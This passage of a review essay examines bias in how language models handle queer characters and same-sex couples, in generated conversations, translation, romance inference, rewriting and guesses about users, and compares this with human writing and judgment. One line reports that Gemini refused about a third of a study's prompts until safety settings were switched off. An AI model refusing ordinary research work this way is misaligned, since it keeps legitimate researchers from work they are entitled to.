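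In one example, Llama 3.1 played a man who, when asked where he worked, said he was an engineer at a factory in a small Midwestern town. When the model played a queer man, he was a librarian at a community centre that was "super inclusive and welcoming". That answer isn't unkind, and plenty of queer men would like the job, but it raises the question of how often the model makes a queer man's work about his identity.

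An early version of the study used a small Llama model to judge whether each text focused more on the person's gender or sexuality than on the setting. When the tested models played an employee talking to a supervisor, the judge found this focus more often for queer employees than for others, by 27 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 64 for Llama 3.1. When the models played the supervisor, the gap was between 0.3 and 10 points. The judge may have made mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast between the roles is large. As supervisors, the models mostly discussed a queer employee's work, but when they played the employee, they changed the subject to gender or sexuality.

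A later version, with newer models, reports the words that best distinguished the three groups. Here is a selection:

| Setting and model | Queer | Cisgender or straight | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, Llama 3.3 | pronouns, journey, bookstore | engineering, sports, sandwich | rivalries, wise, footsteps |
| Friends, Qwen3.5 | pronouns, community, acceptance | electrician, sports, plumbing | disagreements, travelling, harmony |
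| Work, Gemma 3 | partner, orientation, inclusivity | delay, cleaning, weekly | promotion, attendance, troubleshoot |
| Doctor, Gemma 3 | transition, pronouns, exploring | thyroid, engineer, mistakes | cramps, scan, malaise |

The queer words mostly concern identity, and the others mostly concern work, illness or lunch, which is close to what Warner's account predicts. But naming the majority did change the text. "Straight" or "cisgender" seems to have led Qwen3.5 to write a tradesman who likes sports, which is also a stereotype.

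Sometimes the majority label also made the conversation about identity. In Gemma's housing conversations, a topic about discrimination, gender and orientation was more common for cisgender or straight people than for people with no label, but it did not distinguish queer people from cisgender or straight people. In Llama's conversations between professors and students, the typical words for cisgender or straight students included "marginalized", "dismissive", "hostile" and "jokes". Some prompts asked the professor to explain a refusal to write a recommendation. The model apparently treated the student's being straight as relevant to the refusal, and so described a student who had made offensive jokes.

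Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the queer characters. They removed the identity terms from 204 texts by each of two models and showed each text to three LGBTQ+ annotators. Some texts might contain no clue, so they used a model in which annotators guess at random on a share p of the texts and recognise a queer speaker with probability θ on the rest. The probability that k of the three annotators say "queer" is then:

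P(k) = C(3, k) × [p × 0.5³ + (1 − p) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ]

C(3, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the three annotators. The value of p has to be large if annotators disagree about many texts, and small if they unanimously label many texts "queer".

For queer characters, p was 0.26 in Llama 3.3 and 0.62 in Gemma 3, and θ was almost exactly 1 in both. So about 74% of Llama's queer characters were recognisable without the label, compared with 38% of Gemma's. Most of Gemma's queer characters talked about a job, a holiday or a family without giving readers a reliable clue. These estimates depend on annotators guessing "queer" half the time when they have no clue, which may not be true.

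Letters of recommendation were another exception, since they covered nearly the same topics for queer and unlabelled students. The wording still differed, with "resilience" and "strength" typical of Gemma's letters for queer students. Praising a student's resilience without mentioning any difficulty leaves the reader to wonder what the difficulty was.

These results are mainly about gender identity. Twelve of the twenty queer phrases describe transgender, nonbinary or genderqueer people, and only five name a gay or lesbian person. "Hormone" and "transition" are weak evidence of how a model treats a gay patient. "Partner" and "orientation" are better evidence, but the study doesn't report separate results for gay and straight people.

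### Struggle, comfort and happy endings

Ostrow and Lopez (2025) do separate them in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*. In August 2024 they asked GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 for stories and descriptions of people from seven groups, including gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexuals. They then found the words most over-represented in the texts about each group compared with the texts as a whole.

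The words used for heterosexual characters included "family", "kindness", "comfort" and "coffee". Those for lesbian characters included "justice" and "equality", and those for bisexual characters included "sexuality". Words about struggle were frequent for lesbian, bisexual and nonbinary characters. One lesbian character faced "discrimination and marginalization" throughout her life, and villagers called a bisexual character "a threat to the village's morals". Ostrow and Lopez do not report the same pattern for gay men, for whom "love" was among the most typical or most frequent words in all three models.

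This comparison is unusually useful because the prompt included the word "heterosexual". That word was as much a cue to write about sexuality as "lesbian" was, but the model wrote about coffee. The study had only 50 texts per group, though, and doesn't report how many stories followed each pattern.

Ostrow and Lopez also asked the models for keywords describing how society sees each group. For heterosexuals, "normal" was among the most frequent keywords from Gemini and Llama 2, as was "traditional" from GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Since the prompt asked about other people's views, a model that answered "normal" may have described the norm correctly without following it. The stories the models wrote are better evidence of whether they follow it.

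Newer models may write gentler stories. *Safe but scripted* used prompts that specified the couple and found no overt bias, such as downgrading a relationship, in 120 stories by GPT-5 and three other recent models. But it also found, on close reading, that each kind of couple had its own formula. Two women formed an "Emotional Haven", two men were "Future Builders", and a man and a woman followed a traditional "Default Template".

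The study calls this benevolent stereotyping. But stories about a man and a woman follow a formula too, so a lack of variety alone doesn't set same-sex couples apart. Over-concentration would make love stories repetitive for every couple. The difference between the formulas is better evidence, although each model wrote only one story per prompt and couple, and the labels come from a qualitative reading. The case for separate scripts would be stronger if readers could guess the couple with the names and pronouns removed.

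### Does a gay character's story have to be about being gay?

Warner's account predicts that a gay character's orientation will need an explanation. In these experiments, that would mean it has to matter to the plot or the conversation, while a straight character's orientation doesn't have to.

A model could learn such a pattern from how writers use labels. Suppose that 20% of stories with a gay character are about being gay, and that all of these use the word "gay". In the other 80%, only one story in ten uses it, because the rest just mention a husband or boyfriend. Among stories that contain the word, the share about being gay is then:

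0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.71

When the prompt says "gay", a model that follows its training text would make 71% of its stories about being gay, although only 20% of gay characters in that text have such a story. The model would only need to have learned that writers tend to use the word when a character's orientation matters to the story, not that gay characters require a justification.

The same reasoning should apply at least as strongly to "heterosexual", which writers hardly ever use unless they are discussing sexuality. The one-word completions and the professor's hostile student fit this expectation, but the stories about coffee and the conversations about plumbing don't. When models write at length, they often seem to make sexual orientation the topic if the label is "gay" or "queer", and to write about something else if it is "straight". The way writers use labels can't easily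 explain that difference.

This is moderate evidence of a demand for explanation. It would be stronger if the studies had included other uncommon labels. A model told to play "a vegetarian employee" will probably talk about food, since that is the only detail given about the employee. If vegetarian employees talk about their diet as much as gay employees talk about being gay, the models are treating any unusual detail as relevant. Gemma's letters and its many unrecognisable characters also show that the demand is not a fixed rule.

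### Could safety training produce the same pattern?

Developers train chatbots to avoid insulting minorities, which could make the chatbots overdo respect. Ghosal and colleagues found that forms of "respect", "diverse", "inclusive" and "fair" were much more common in conversations involving queer people. If a chatbot writes a landlord who assures a gay tenant that the building welcomes everyone but tells a straight tenant about the parking, it may have learned this from raters who liked the assurance.

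Cheng and colleagues suspected something similar in model-written descriptions of people by race and gender. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinctive word only for women, and "powerful" only for Black people. They suggest that attempts to reduce bias may have caused this, and that such attempts can backfire. People normally mention things because they are relevant, so praising only women for independence implies that independence is unusual in a woman.

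Safety training explains well the tone of the newer models and why closed models were less toxic when a prompt contained any label about gender or sexuality. It can't explain why BERT and RoBERTa, which had no such training, still treated queer-marked people differently. It also doesn't obviously explain stories in which villagers condemn a bisexual neighbour, although a model trained to write sympathetically about minorities might describe their suffering. Most likely, models learned from their training text to write differently about people labelled queer, and later training replaced many of the threats in these stories with supportive details such as inclusive community centres.

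Ostrow and Lopez switched off the adjustable safety settings because Gemini had refused about a third of their prompts. The prompts it hadn't refused produced much the same text with the settings on or off. Safety training may still have shaped the text, because switching off the settings doesn't undo what the model learned in fine-tuning.

Tint offers more direct evidence of guardrails. Questions that a classifier marked as heteronormative drew more guarded answers, such as refusals that began by explaining what an AI model cannot do. But heterosexuality was hardly the reason for the caution in two of the examples. One question was about mental games to play with men, which Gemma refused because it involved manipulation, and the other was about why people hate Hillary Clinton.

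In another experiment, Tint measured how close 500 pairs of Quora questions were to 57 LGBTQ+ slang terms. In all seven models, questions closer to the slang drew more negative emotion and less positive emotion. Tint concludes that guardrails catch open prejudice but miss subtler bias. However, the questions were a random sample, so most probably contained no queer slang, and Tint did not compare the results with those for other slang. A model that responds more negatively to informal language in general could give the same result.

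A better test would give "the gay employee" and "the straight employee" to the same model before and after fine-tuning. If the gay employee already talks mainly about being gay before fine-tuning, safety training did not create the pattern. If the pattern appears only afterwards, safety training or another part of fine-tuning is more likely the source. A norm might still be involved, because the raters may have wanted to hear that a gay employee's office was inclusive and not noticed when a straight employee didn't mention it.

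## What models do when a text describes a same-sex couple

A model writing a story about a gay employee decides nearly everything about him, but it has much less freedom when it translates or edits a text. If a female lawyer in a Spanish novel has a wife, she should have one in the English translation too, however common such couples are in the population.

Tests of fidelity to a text answer the frequency objection more directly than counts of couples in stories, because the text supplies the evidence and a researcher can count errors without choosing a population to compare the model with. The researcher compares the model's errors on two versions of the same text, one with a same-sex couple and one with a different-sex couple. The more clearly the text describes the couple, the more a gap in errors proves. The ending of a Spanish noun can establish that a couple is same-sex, but an affectionate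 conversation between two people with women's names can't.

### A lawyer and her wife

In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) tested the translation services that Google, Amazon and Microsoft offered in 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They used templates to combine 50 occupations, each in a male and a female form, with five activities (such as kissing, marrying and having a child) and six words for a partner. This produced up to 3,000 sentences in each of Spanish, French and Italian, which the services translated into English.

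One of the Spanish sentences is "La abogada besó a su esposa", which means "The lawyer kissed her wife". *Abogada* means a female lawyer (a man would be *abogado*) and *esposa* means wife, but *su* can mean "his" or "her". The English word "lawyer" doesn't show gender, so the system has to take the lawyer's gender from the ending of *abogada* and express it in the pronoun. If it writes "The lawyer kissed his wife", it has turned the two women into a man and a woman, and the reader can't detect the error from the English alone.

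Stewart and Mihalcea counted a translation as correct if the English pronoun matched the gender of the Spanish subject. Amazon's system did best, choosing the correct pronoun in 100% of the sentences about different-sex couples and 51% of those about same-sex couples.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because a system could reach it by ignoring the lawyer and guessing from the partner:

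| Spanish sentence | Correct English | Guess from the partner alone |
|---|---|---|
| La abogada besó a su esposo | her husband | her husband |
| El abogado besó a su esposa | his wife | his wife |
| La abogada besó a su esposa | her wife | his wife |
| El abogado besó a su esposo | his husband | her husband |

A system that always guessed this way would score 100% on different-sex couples and 0% on same-sex couples. Amazon's system behaved as though it used the lawyer's gender in about half the sentences and the partner's gender in the rest.

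Accuracy also varied widely around the 51% average depending on the partner word. Stewart and Mihalcea's regression on the same-sex sentences implies that the odds of a correct pronoun were about twenty times lower for "husband" and "wife" than for "fiancé" and "fiancée". They estimated Amazon's accuracy on a Spanish sentence about a woman in an average occupation at about 86% if she has a fiancée, 81% if she has a girlfriend and 24% if she has a wife.

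### Why the pronoun changes

Translation systems are known to use masculine forms by default, for instance turning "the doctor" into *el doctor*. This could explain why the services translated a female lawyer with a wife as a man, but not why they replaced a correct "his" with "her" in sentences about male couples. They did slightly worse on male couples than on female ones, although a masculine default would have helped them there.

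A better explanation is that "his wife" and "her husband" are far more common phrases than "her wife" and "his husband". Stewart and Mihalcea suggest that the systems favour fluent English over a faithful translation. This would also fit the result for fiancées. Writers often confuse "fiancé" with "fiancée", and women call their female friends "girlfriends", so "her fiancée" and "her girlfriend" are probably familiar phrases even in text about straight women, while "her wife" is not.

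On this explanation, frequency causes the error but doesn't justify it, because *abogada* has already told the reader that the lawyer is a woman.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the couple is two women or two men. Suppose that 3% of lawyers of either gender have a partner of their own gender, and that there are as many female lawyers as male ones. "His wife" would be the better reading of *la abogada* only if Spanish writers called at least 3% of male lawyers *abogada*, which they don't. For *el abogado* with a husband, "her husband" becomes the better reading if writers use the masculine form for a little over 3% of female lawyers. That is quite possible, since Stewart and Mihalcea mention that speakers still debate masculine titles for women. Some of the errors about men may therefore be reasonable readings, which makes the sentences about two women the cleaner test.

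The same ambiguity might help explain why the results differed by occupation. Accuracy for same-sex couples was 15% for judges and 66% for athletes, and it tended to be lower in jobs with higher incomes and older workers. Stewart and Mihalcea suspect that the systems learned more conservative norms for such jobs. Or Spanish, French and Italian writers may use the masculine form more often for a woman in a prestigious job, which would make the noun a less reliable clue to gender.

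A model can override what a text says about a couple without following a norm about couples. The AI Incident Database describes an experiment with an old riddle in which a surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son" after the boy's father has been hurt in a crash. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Researchers changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that she was his mother. This error isn't evidence of a norm that surgeons should be women. The riddle was presumably so common in the models' training data that they gave its usual answer without using the new information. A model that writes "his wife" about a man in a same-sex couple may likewise be repeating a common phrase without using what the text says.

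Stewart and Mihalcea could have checked this with sentences that don't mention a couple. If a system translates "La abogada vendió su coche" as "The lawyer sold his car", it loses the lawyer's gender whether or not the sentence mentions a wife. If it reliably writes "her car" but still writes "his wife", the word "wife" is causing the error. Comparing "her wife" with equally rare phrases would also show whether the system changes mentions of same-sex couples more often than other rare wording.

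Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the language models that many people now use for translation. *Translate With Care* (2025) covers GPT-4 and Google Translate, among others, but it concerns source languages without grammatical gender and isn't about couples. In Finnish, for example, *hän* means both "he" and "she", so a sentence about a lawyer and a wife can leave the lawyer's gender open. A translation that says "his wife" would then be assuming that the lawyer is a man, which is usually correct.

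### Film dialogue with the names changed

*On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) tests whether models infer from a conversation that the speakers are a couple. The researchers gave three models from 2023 (two sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B) conversations from film scripts and asked them to choose the speakers' relationship from 13 types. They counted "lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" as romantic. Then they changed the names and left the dialogue as it was.

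The study started with 327 conversations between a man and a woman. Its test of gender used only the 271 without words such as "sir" or "father" that would clash with the speakers' new names. For each racial or ethnic group, the study used up to 30 first names, ranging from those almost only men have to those almost only women have, and tried every pairing.

Their main measure was recall, the share of romantic conversations that a model labelled as romantic. Recall was lower for two men's names or two women's names than for a man's and a woman's. For example, Llama2-7B labelled one conversation between spouses as romantic under one pair of names but not under another. It missed more romances between two men than between two women. That may be because it associates women with romance in general, since one woman's name paired with an anonymous "X" also raised recall a little, from 0.64 to 0.69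 for white names.

When both speakers were anonymous, "X" and "Y", baseline recall was 0.69 for Llama2-7B, 0.30 for Llama2-13B and 0.20 for Mistral-7B. Llama2-7B's recall was clearly different with several pairs of names, so the names were influencing its answers.

Sancheti and colleagues checked in two ways whether gender was responsible. First, they tested whether lines that sounded odd under a name of the other gender might have confused the models. They gave the man's lines a woman's name and the woman's lines a man's, and recall barely changed. Second, they trained a simple classifier to read the gender of a name from Llama2-7B's internal representation of it. The classifier was right for 99.9% of white names but only 53% of Asian names, no better than always choosing the more common gender. The gap in recall between pairs of women and mixed-gender pairs was also smaller for Asian names,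 as we would expect if the model needs to recognise the genders before it can treat the pairs differently.

### How far base rates excuse the missed romances

A model that relied only on frequency would identify fewer romances between people of the same gender, like the reader who doubted that the two women holding hands were lovers.

In these film scripts, the starting probability that a conversation is romantic is more than three quarters for a man and a woman and zero for two people of the same gender. A model whose predictions accurately reflected such films would therefore give a low probability to two men in one of them being lovers. Sancheti and colleagues also had to make their same-sex couples by renaming different-sex ones, so their experiment can't show how well a model recognises dialogue written for two women.

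Llama2-7B could hardly tell romantic conversations from others by the dialogue alone. The published scores for anonymous speakers imply that it labeled 146 of 212 romantic conversations (69%) as romantic, but also 37 of the 59 others (63%). Sancheti and colleagues point out that its precision, the share of its romantic labels that were correct, stayed between 0.78 and 0.84 for every kind of pairing, but labeling every conversation romantic would give a precision of 0.78.

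Llama2-7B was only about 1.1 times as likely to label speakers as romantic partners when they really were a couple as when they were not. A model that gets so little information from the dialogue has to rely on its prior assumptions about the names. The lower recall for same-sex pairs may therefore mostly reflect that prior rather than a failure to update on good evidence. Llama2-13B made better use of the dialogue (30% against 17%), but it still missed most of the romances, whatever the speakers' names.

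Removing conversations with gendered words was sensible, but it presumably also removed those in which one speaker calls the other "husband" or "wife", which is the strongest evidence of a romantic relationship a dialogue can contain. Sorting the conversations by how openly romantic they are would help. If the model still labeled two women "friends" when they got engaged in the conversation, frequency would be a poor explanation.

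The objection has much less force against the translation test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asks models whether a man or a woman is more likely to be a doctor when both have performed surgery. Even if most surgeons are men, that hardly matters once we know both people have operated on somebody. The ending of *abogada* is similar evidence, because it marks the lawyer as a woman. The translation system also doesn't have to judge whether two women are in love, because the sentence states that one is the other's wife.

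A guess that makes good use of base rates can still be unfair to the people it is wrong about. Sancheti and colleagues imagine an advertiser that offers cheap home loans to couples whom a model identifies as married from their social media posts. Two women married to each other would be more likely to miss the offer, and so pay more for their house, than a husband and wife who write the same things to each other.

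Neither this test nor the translation test seems to have a published repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models probably understand film dialogue far better than Llama2-7B did, so the characters' names should affect their answers less. A gap that remained would be more telling than the original one.

### Who "he" is in a report about a death

Some of the same problems arise in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In *Adapting Coreference Resolution for Processing Violent Death Narratives*, Uppunda, Cochran and colleagues (2021) applied an older system to reports of homicides and suicides collected by the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. In one report about a 50-year-old man, the system linked a "he" to the wrong person. The researchers attribute the error partly to the system's incorrect assumption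 about the victim's sexual orientation.

The mistake matters because the reports often don't state sexual orientation, and social scientists use the gender of a victim's partner to identify gay and lesbian victims. About 5% of the victims in the database are lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender. If a program misidentifies a male victim's male partner as someone else, research on suicide among gay men may omit the victim's death.

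We can't tell how much of the system's poor performance came from such presumptions, because it scored 21.8 out of 100 on the reports in general, which are terse and full of jargon. Training on 20 of the reports raised its score to 61.4. Uppunda and colleagues then added altered copies of the training reports, for example changing "girlfriend" to "partner" or switching a person's gender. This raised the score by 1.4 points overall and by about 5 points on 30 reports about LGBT people. The larger gain on those reports suggests that the system had been relying on the usual pattern of genders, although 30 reports is a small sample.

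### Rewrites that change the writer

*ProText* tests rewriting, which is closer to what people now ask of chatbots. A hundred people wrote 640 short texts, mostly in the style of messages and emails, and in April 2025 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each one twice, as journalism and as comedy. The benchmark measures whether a rewrite changes or invents the gender of the main person in the text, so its examples about couples are incidental.

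One writer announced an engagement to Kelsey and looked forward to calling "her my wife". In Gemini's comic version, Kelsey has agreed "to make an honest man out of me". This is presumption, because the original doesn't give the writer's gender. The rewrite that gave Emma's heartbroken ex the pronoun "his" is another example. GPT-4o's change of Eli Thompson into a woman is closer to override, but the text has no pronoun for Eli, and a name is weaker evidence than *abogada*. Rios-Sialer found a similar mistake in stories where Claude turned a nurse into a woman despite the words "his partner".

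The same two models often avoided the problem. When another writer was about to call Joselyn "my wife", GPT-4o wrote about a "local resident" and "their engagement". Gemini described a gift for "my husband" as one for the customer's husband, again using "their". So neither model consistently treated a person with a wife as a man.

Cases like Eli's were rare. All the side findings together make up 2.2% of the data, or roughly 56 of the 2,560 rewrites if each counts once. Assumptions about couples must number fewer than that, because the figure also includes a hunter who became "his" without any mention of a partner, and a Mr. Jackson whom Gemini turned into a family because the text called him "they". A proper rate would count only texts that mention a partner, since a model can't make this mistake in the others.

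*ProText* nevertheless concludes that when a text contained gendered pronouns, the models almost never got a gender wrong, and did so only to enforce heteronormative assumptions. This would be striking evidence that models override what a text says if the benchmark reported the number of such cases and included an equal number of texts about different-sex couples for comparison. Its lead author, Kotek, writes in a blog post that reviewers first asked why the team hadn't used more models and prompts. Kotek expects that adding more would give the same results, which may be right for the common errors, but it is much harder to be confident about errors involving couples because there are so few examples.

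### Guessing who the user is from a spouse

According to Kotek, a model sometimes inferred that a writer who mentioned a husband was a woman. Such an inference will usually be correct. Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011), in *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, studied English tweets from the winter of 2009–10 and guessed each user's gender from their first name. Among the users who wrote "my husband", 93% had women's names. "My wife" came from men 87% of the time and "my girlfriend" 73%.

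These percentages are rough. Same-sex marriage was legal in few places at the time, so most of the women who wrote "my wife" were probably joking, quoting someone or using a name that the program misread. Many women also call a friend "my girlfriend". Guessing a writer's gender from a mention of a spouse may have been more than 93% accurate then, and may be less accurate now that many more people have a spouse of their own gender.

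A model can have high average accuracy even when all its errors fall on one group, as in the table of lawyers. For example, a chatbot that always infers that a user who writes "my husband" is a woman will be wrong about every man who mentions his husband.

A wrong guess matters more when it affects later answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot, built on a Llama 2 model, with a panel that displays what the model appears to have inferred about the user. The researchers read this from the model's internal activity with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to pick out one attribute. In a small user study, a man who hadn't mentioned his gender asked what to wear to a friend's birthday party and got suggestions for dresses. The panel showed that the system had classified him as a woman.

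Averaged over all turns, the probes were 59% accurate for women and 70% accurate for men. Users could also correct the panel and ask for a new answer. One woman found that she got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better setting "didn't actually match my profile".

It is less certain that the model keeps a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed the conversations used to train the probes with a classifier based only on words and short strings of letters, without a language model. It was 92–98% accurate, while the probes that let users change the model's answers had scored 91–96%. The probes may have picked up only clues in the users' wording, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the model has an internal idea of the user's gender. The model's answers changed when users corrected the panel, which is better evidence that something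 in the model was affecting its advice.

The dashboard study didn't test what happens when someone mentions a spouse. The method in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) would suit this question, because it probes the model's representation of a user after the user's introduction and again after one, three and six more rounds of conversation. A user could mention a wife at the start and only later mention being a woman. If the model had presumed the user was a man only because men mention wives more often than women do, that guess should disappear once she says she is a woman. A chatbot that still recommended men's suits would be overriding what she had told it.

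## How people write and judge the same cases

People also leave out same-sex couples or misread them, and language models learn from what people write. A model may make these mistakes no more often than the people who wrote its training text, or it may make them more often.

### Joe and Sherry get married

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, gave people the opening words of a story and asked them to finish it on their phones. One opening was "Sherry was happy to be marrying", and some participants saw "Joe" in place of "Sherry". The researchers kept the work of 414 people, who each wrote seven stories. Six of the seven were about doctors, detectives and other characters, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

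Of these participants, 74 wrote unaided. The other 340 saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on a phone keyboard. The suggestions came from Llama 2, which the researchers had secretly prompted to steer each wedding toward either a different-sex or a same-sex couple.

A second model read the finished stories and recorded the partner's gender, which about 89% of them specified. Baumler and Daumé report the ratio of different-sex to same-sex couples. Their ratios and test statistics together imply the counts in this table:

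| Opening and suggestions | Different-sex couples | Same-sex couples | Ratio | Same-sex share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe, none | 24 | 2 | 12.00 | 8% |
| Joe, straight | 67 | 6 | 11.17 | 8% |
| Joe, queer | 54 | 18 | 3.00 | 25% |
| Sherry, none | 34 | 6 | 5.67 | 15% |
| Sherry, straight | 66 | 8 | 8.25 | 11% |
| Sherry, queer | 46 | 32 | 1.44 | 41% |

Baumler and Daumé conclude that people who get no suggestions "default to heteronormative stories". Their evidence is only that most of the couples were a man and a woman, and they did not control for how common such couples are. Of the 66 couples written without suggestions, 8 (12%) were same-sex, compared with rough estimates of 3% to 9% for real couples.

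With so few stories, the true share could be from about 5% to 22%. Some of the eight couples may also be accidental. About a third of the participants rated their English as elementary or limited, and someone who didn't know that Sherry is usually a woman's name could have given the character a wife. Still, there is no sign that these writers left same-sex couples out.

Unaided participants did underrepresent women detectives. When they continued a story about a detective's partner, 13% of the partners whose gender they specified were women, compared with 26.3% of American detectives in 2023.

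Suggestions of a different-sex partner made little difference to the weddings. Suggestions of a wife for Sherry raised the proportion of her stories with a wife from 14% to 36%, a statistically significant increase. For Joe, suggestions of a husband raised the proportion with a husband from 7% to 20%, which was not significant. But only 29 people wrote about Joe without suggestions, so a real effect of that size could easily have failed to reach significance.

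The individual words give firmer evidence that participants treated Joe and Sherry differently. Participants rejected words that would have given Joe a husband more often than words that would have given either Joe or Sherry a wife.

A norm could explain this, but the writer may also have already pictured a bride. The detective stories suggest a way to distinguish these explanations. Baumler and Daumé asked participants how competent their ten closest friends considered straight men and women to be. Participants who said their friends rated women higher wrote about as many women detectives unaided as those who said the opposite, but were more likely to accept a suggested woman. So attitudes can affect what people accept without affecting what they write unaided. The equivalent test for weddings would compare writers who disapprove of same-sex marriage with writers who merely don't expect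 it.

These results show that correcting the model alone has a limited effect on what people write. Even when every suggestion pointed toward a same-sex couple, two thirds of the couples were different-sex. If a model suggested a wife for Sherry half the time, about 23% of her stories would include one, assuming a linear trend between the two extremes. By the same method, Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time for women to reach their real share of detectives.

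The 23% figure is already well above the share of real couples who are same-sex, so whether it is too low depends on the target. Writers also reduced the effect of bias in the other direction by still including some same-sex couples when every suggestion was straight. Longer suggestions might influence people more than single words do. Participants with elementary English overrode fewer suggestions than the rest, so a biased keyboard could affect their writing more.

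### Husbands, wives and gammon

Recorded telephone calls show how people mention relationships they actually have. Kitzinger (2005), in *Speaking as a heterosexual*, re-examined the recordings on which the founders of conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk, built their field. In these calls, people let each other know in passing that they were heterosexual by mentioning a husband or in-laws, or by saying "we" without explaining who else they meant.

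Kitzinger's companion study, *Heteronormativity in action* (2005), examined 59 after-hours calls to a doctor. The callers used family terms in ways that assumed a married couple with children. In one call, a woman tells a doctor, whom she has never spoken to before, that her husband isn't very well. In another, a man asks the doctor to come and see his wife, and the doctor asks for "her name". Both callers imply that they are heterosexual without announcing it, and the doctors don't treat this as noteworthy.

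Land and Kitzinger (2005), in *Speaking as a Lesbian*, compared such calls with 150 from five lesbian households in England. When these women spoke to family and friends, they mentioned their partners just as casually. One rang her mother to ask whether "we" should put a glaze on some gammon, and another told her father that "we" had been pottering around. Llama 3.1, by contrast, kept returning to gender or sexuality in conversations where it played a queer employee. The women sometimes talked about being gay, as when one told her father she had entered a gay talent contest, but many of their calls were about drains, bills and insurance. The volunteers chose which calls to record, so we can't use the recordings to estimate how often each topic comes up.

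The women usually said "partner" or "spouse" to strangers. Land and Kitzinger found no call in which one of them revealed her partner's gender in the opening moments, although the callers with husbands and wives had done so. When a stranger did learn that a caller was a lesbian, it was almost always because she had corrected the stranger's presumption that her partner was male.

In one call, Janice asked for car insurance for "self and spouse". The call taker later told her that some questions applied "to yourself and your husband", and Janice just said "Okay". She could have interrupted, but that would have turned a conversation about motoring offences into one about her marriage. Speakers can also use the right word in their next answer and carry on, which conversation analysts call an embedded correction. If one speaker says "police" and the other replies with "cops", the first may switch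 to "cops" without either discussing it.

The call taker's guess is weaker evidence of a norm than it seems, because same-sex couples could not marry in the United Kingdom at the time, so a woman's spouse under British law was a man. The calls in which someone referred to a woman's "partner" as "he" are stronger evidence, because "partner" leaves the gender open. Yet these presumptions seem to have been easy to correct. Land and Kitzinger mention three calls in which the other person accepted the correction, two about car insurance and one involving a dentist. An ordinary guess based on frequency should be this easy to correct, although the lesbian callers still had to do the correcting.

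Speakers in the recordings sometimes said "they're a gay couple", but according to Land and Kitzinger no one ever says "they're a heterosexual couple". Haspelmath's account predicts that "gay" should become unnecessary where same-sex couples are the usual kind. A conversation between two lesbians hints at this. One complained that she was "going with three bloody couples", without specifying that they were lesbian couples. But the women don't seem to have begun labelling heterosexual couples either, which is closer to what Berlant and Warner would expect. The recordings come from five households whose relatives and callers are mostly heterosexual, so they can't show which account is right.

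Rarity can explain why people notice when a man mentions his husband, but not why they object to it as "flaunting". Land and Kitzinger cite a study in which more than a third of respondents raised this worry about gay people without being asked. After the British politician Alan Duncan came out in 2002, someone wrote to a newspaper that they were "under no pressure to state that I am heterosexual". Yet the woman who rang the doctor about her husband had in effect stated that she was heterosexual.

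Conversation analysis is much better at showing how people do something than how often they do it. Stokoe and Speer (2017), in *Conversation Analysis, Language, and Sexuality*, quote a warning from Gail Jefferson, one of the field's founders, that researchers may think one group behaves in a certain way only because they notice the cases that fit. The apparent difference between groups can disappear when someone counts the cases.

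Stokoe and Speer draw on more than 250 calls to a company that sold windows. In one, a saleswoman asked a male customer whether it was "just yourself" or "mister'n missus", then trailed off with another "or". The last "or" left room for other answers, but a man who lived with his husband would have had to supply his own, as would a man who lived with his girlfriend or his brother. The usual customer here is married as well as heterosexual, which is the complication Cohen raised.

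The saleswoman also had less excuse than the insurance call taker. She had to ask anyway, and "Does anyone else live there?" would have taken no longer.

### Guessing from faces and voices

Psychologists have tested the presumption of heterosexuality more directly by asking people to judge strangers' sexual orientation. *The straight categorization bias* (Alt, Lick and Johnson, 2020) reports that people label others straight more often than gay, and that this bias is larger than their ability to tell the difference.

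In *The Sound of Voice*, a 2015 study, listeners judged 63% of heterosexual speakers and 61% of gay speakers to be straight. They were therefore right about 63% of the heterosexual speakers but only 39% of the gay ones. This gap arose because they gave nearly the same mix of answers whoever was speaking, and most of those answers were "straight".

Signal detection theory separates ability from bias. It uses the hit rate (here, the share of gay speakers whom listeners called gay) and the false-alarm rate (the share of heterosexual speakers whom they called gay):

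sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. With a hit rate of 39% and a false-alarm rate of 37%, sensitivity is about 0.05 and bias about 0.31. A sensitivity of 0 would mean listeners could not tell the speakers apart, and a positive bias means they tended to answer "straight".

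Whether that lean is excessive depends on how many of the speakers the listeners expected to be gay. If 3% were gay, listeners who could barely tell the voices apart would do best to answer "straight" every time, and these listeners gave that answer only 62% of the time. If half were gay, they had no reason to lean either way. People who take part in a study of gay and heterosexual voices may well expect to hear more gay speakers than usual, so we need to know what proportion these listeners expected.

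Lick and Johnson addressed this in six studies published in 2016. In the first, participants believed that each person they judged had a 50% chance of being gay. In the second, the researchers told them what proportion of the set was gay, and in the third, the researchers varied that proportion. Participants took some account of the numbers but still favoured "straight". So a belief that few of the people they judged were gay can't fully explain this preference.

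This separates the bias from the stated base rate, but not entirely from the frequency people have experienced. People who have been right for years in presuming that strangers are straight might keep doing so in a laboratory, even if they believe what the experimenter tells them.

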